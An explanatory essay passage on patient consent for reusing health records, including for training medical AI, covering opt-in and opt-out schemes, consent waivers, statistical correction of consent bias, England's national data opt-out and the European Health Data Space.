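Better explanations will not persuade people who have good reasons to fear data sharing. Mulrine and colleagues spent six months in 2019 with ten community organisations in Teesside, an industrial area of north-east England. The organisations worked with people such as asylum seekers, women leaving abusive partners, transgender people and men recovering from addiction. The greatest concerns were about records of drug use, sexual health and mental health. For a gay or transgender asylum seeker, disclosure outside the health service could be life-threatening.

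Bad experiences of care also shaped people's views. One composite account, drawn from several participants, describes a transgender woman whose doctor referred to her as a man and suggested psychiatric help when she objected. Mulrine and colleagues argue that the organisations receiving data should become trustworthy before asking for trust. They also cite research in which ethnic minority students grew more concerned about genetic research as they learned more about it.

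This suggests remedies other than a better consent form, such as training clinicians and setting firm limits on who receives the data. However, the study did not measure whether such changes would lead more people from these groups to share their records.

### Changing who is included

The experiments in Freiburg and Greifswald show that convenience affects how many people take part, but they provide little evidence about who the additional participants are.

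The evidence on who is included is better for changes to the consent rules. Opt-out consent largely removed the skew towards better-off parents in the South Australian trial, and dropping the consent requirement in Auckland brought in many of the sickest women. Neither study trained a model on the resulting data, but both rule changes altered the mix of patients a model could learn from.

### The argument for a waiver

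A consent waiver lets researchers use patients' records without asking them. Song argues for waivers in studies of existing health records, which involve no physical procedures and often no contact with the patient. The possible harms are mainly to patients' privacy and their freedom to refuse. But asking for consent is costly, and the patients who agree may differ from those who do not. Song thinks a waiver can be justified on balance if researchers protect the data well, especially for urgent research such as that on COVID-19.

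Song adds that consent is a poor measure of autonomy. Many people misunderstand what they sign, and neither they nor the researchers can foresee every later use or risk. Other safeguards do not depend on consent. European data protection law, for instance, requires secure systems, notice of serious breaches and a formal risk assessment before large-scale use of sensitive data. Song would still require consent when researchers collect new data, but would rely on an ethics board or a risk assessment to evaluate each use of existing records.

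Patients who cannot foresee how researchers will use their data might reasonably want more control, including the chance to object later, so the point about misunderstanding does not clearly favour waivers. A waiver also leaves patients relying entirely on the data holder's safeguards. In July 2026, NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that staff of Palantir, an American technology company, could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*).

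### Can statistics correct the bias instead?

The case for consent waivers would be much weaker if researchers could correct consent bias statistically. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben argued in 2013 that statistical techniques could correct it and that others had overestimated its impact. According to Song, critics replied that the nature, direction and size of the bias differ from study to study, which makes it hard to know how to adjust for it.

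The evidence partly supports Rothstein and Shoben. The error in Auckland's overall survival figure was small, and weighting removed most of the measurable bias in UK Biobank. But the critics are right that the direction of the bias varies, since Auckland and Geneva had opposite results.

The stronger objection is that correction requires information about people who did not consent, including how many of them were ill, and a strict consent rule may forbid the hospital to examine that information.

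An ethics committee could compromise between always requiring consent and waiving it altogether. It could let a hospital count its non-consenting patients by age, language and diagnosis, without releasing their records for research. These counts would help developers correct some of the bias, but small groups would still have too few records, so some cases would still need a waiver.

### Privacy rules and unequal care

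In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, the legal scholar Barbara Evans (2023) argues that consent rules can make care less equal. A decision-support system works best for people like those in its training data, so if groups with bad experiences of research refuse consent more often, the system will serve them less well. The risks of sharing data can also be greater for some groups. An undocumented migrant may fear deportation if records leak, and an American woman may fear prosecution over gynaecological care.

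Evans also questions how much privacy a refusal protects, because a model can infer things about someone who refused if enough similar people agree. Evans criticises the view that privacy is a person's right to control information. The alternative is the older medical tradition, in which patients disclose what their doctors need to know and the law obliges doctors to keep it confidential. American medical privacy law already largely follows this tradition. By Evans's count, 22 of the 27 legal routes for sharing or reusing health data in the HIPAA privacy rule require no consent.

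Evans acknowledges that software companies do not have the same duties of confidentiality as doctors, so those duties would have to be extended to them. Consent requirements are only one cause of biased data. Because American developers can already use de-identified records without asking patients, her argument applies mainly to proposals to require permission more widely, such as the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. No one knows to what extent consent rules have caused unequal care so far.

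### The argument for asking

Some ethicists think skewed results do not justify overriding a person's choice. Evans quotes Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, who held that waiving consent requires a better reason than the risk that asking for it would bias a study or make it impossible. On this view, a patient's authority over her records does not depend on whether researchers would use them well. Evans objects that this requires researchers to sacrifice scientific validity, and in medicine that sacrifice harms other patients.

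In *EPF's position on establishing an opt-out system* (2023), the European Patients' Forum accepts that letting people object to the use of their data could make it less representative. But it warns that denying them control could reduce their trust in doctors and lead some to avoid care. Patients who avoid care leave no records, so a consent waiver intended to include them would fail.

Past misuse makes such fears reasonable. The Tuskegee study was far worse than reading old records without permission, but records have been misused too. The campaign group medConfidential, in *GPDOO numbers* (2026), says that Public Health England gave data to a tobacco company's study of the causes of cancer. All four groups that Wiertz and Boldt interviewed were uneasy about research without consent, though for different reasons.

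### What silence means

Opt-out rules treat silence as agreement and opt-in rules treat it as refusal, and either can be wrong. Among the patients in Nijmegen who had not responded but gave staff a decision by telephone, 316 agreed to the use of their records and 47 refused. The two possible mistakes are not equally serious, since wrongly assuming refusal loses a record, while wrongly assuming agreement means using it against the patient's wishes. Staff also failed to reach many people, who may have felt differently.

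Neither assumption fits a patient who has an unanswered question and has not decided. An opt-out overrides such a patient unless she knows about it, can get an answer and can object without much effort. An opt-in rule prevents her data from being used without permission but leaves her question unanswered, and if many people like her are missing from the data, a model may work less well for them. Song points out that an opt-out scheme becomes very similar to opt-in if it gives everyone enough information.

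*Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* (Ito and Nakamura, 2025) reports an online survey in which 95.0% of 2,000 people would have stayed in an opt-out scheme for sharing records between hospitals and clinics, although about half had concerns about it. Under opt-in, 29.5% would have joined.

Ito and Nakamura propose a two-step scheme that registers patients by default but asks for explicit consent when a clinician needs to see the record. This raised the hypothetical rate to 68.5%. The second step works for treatment because the patient is there to answer. Researchers who want thousands of old records would have to contact every patient, and would again face the problem of patients who don't reply.

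### The NHS national data opt-out

England's national data opt-out is a large-scale example of this. People can set or change their choice online or in the NHS App, and it stays on record even after they die, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. An older "type 1" objection, held by the GP practice, stops the practice from releasing the patient's confidential information for purposes other than care. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out* explains that practices cannot see whether a patient has used the national opt-out. NHS England's *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice* describes the arrangements as complex and potentially confusing.

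On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of people had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. But in its survey of 1,279 UK adults that month, 27% thought they had opted out, 36% did not know that they could, and another 21% were unsure. Some of the 27% may have been thinking of the type 1 objection, but most were probably mistaken, so the NHS takes their silence as agreement even though they believe they have refused.

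Most of the people who have opted out did so during public disputes. In May 2021 the government announced a plan to collect GP records in a central database. Tazare et al. found from NHS figures that 1.34 million people opted out in June alone, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. A plan to use data without asking each patient can therefore lead people to withdraw their records from research datasets.

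A smaller rise followed in 2026, when about 60,000 more people, or 0.1% of the population, opted out in four months (Stanciuc, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, 2026). In a letter to MPs dated 21 August, the health innovation minister, James Frith, attributed the rise to media interest and said he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir, which runs the NHS's Federated Data Platform. (He also put the opt-out rate before the 2021 dispute at below 1%, which conflicts with the NHS figures that Tazare et al. used.) In November the government confirmed that Palantir would stay until 2029. The Doctors' Association UK called this a missed opportunity to rebuild trust (DAUK, *Palantir*, 2026).

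Opting out may not achieve what these patients want. In a statement that was later revised, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England, explained that the opt-out did not apply to the platform because the NHS was then using it only to support care. A patient who opted out in protest at Palantir would have had their data removed from many research datasets but not from the platform.

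This opt-out tends to exclude different patients than opt-in does. Opt-in in Nijmegen lost many of the oldest patients, but in England in June 2021, 2.8% of people aged 90 and over had opted out, compared with 6.4% of people in their thirties. Women opted out more often than men (5.5% against 4.4%), and local rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Tazare et al. found no clear link with deprivation, but they had only area-level data on deprivation and no data on ethnicity or illness.

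The effect on national averages is probably small. If 20% of people who had opted out had a disease, compared with 10% of everyone else, a dataset without the people who opted out would understate the disease's frequency by about half a percentage point. The error could be larger in places like Oldham, or for a rare condition whose patients often opt out. Tazare et al. also showed with simulated data that if anxiety and a rare cancer both affect who opts out, the two can appear linked when they are not.

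MedConfidential argues that if opt-outs had materially affected patients, researchers using the national pandemic data would have said so loudly. This is some evidence against a large effect, but not against smaller ones, because researchers cannot examine the records of people who opted out.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is introducing an opt-out for the secondary use of health data across its member states. Secondary use means using records for something other than the patient's own care, and the permitted purposes include research and training AI for medical devices. According to *If it wasn’t for us, there would be no data* (Bedenik, Geaney and colleagues, 2025), the European Health Data Space regulation took effect on 26 March 2025, and important parts will apply from March 2029. For some kinds of data, including genetic data, the rules on secondary use will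 apply only from March 2031.

Researchers and companies will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, then analyse the data in a secure computer system. They will normally receive anonymised data. If these are not enough for the purpose, the body can provide pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity. The regulation prohibits some uses, such as advertising or refusing someone insurance.

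Patients will not have to consent, but they will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. An opt-out will not stop projects that already have a permit. Countries may pass laws that let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out, for certain important purposes and under strict conditions. The European Patients' Forum had wanted a single EU-wide system, with exceptions only for public health emergencies and regulation. The final law gives everyone the same basic right to opt out, but each country will set up its own system for doing so.

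As of December 2026, neither the permits nor the right to opt out applies yet. Once they do, patients' data can be released in this way unless they object, even in countries such as Germany where hospitals now seek broad consent. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who could not read the consent form would then be included by default. She could object only if someone had told her about the right in a language she understands.

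It is hard to predict who will opt out. Bedenik and colleagues held focus groups with 35 people in Ireland, including patients, researchers and clinicians. Some clinicians feared that high opt-out rates would make the data less representative, while patients wanted more say over who used their records. But one patient doubted that she would want to hear about every use.
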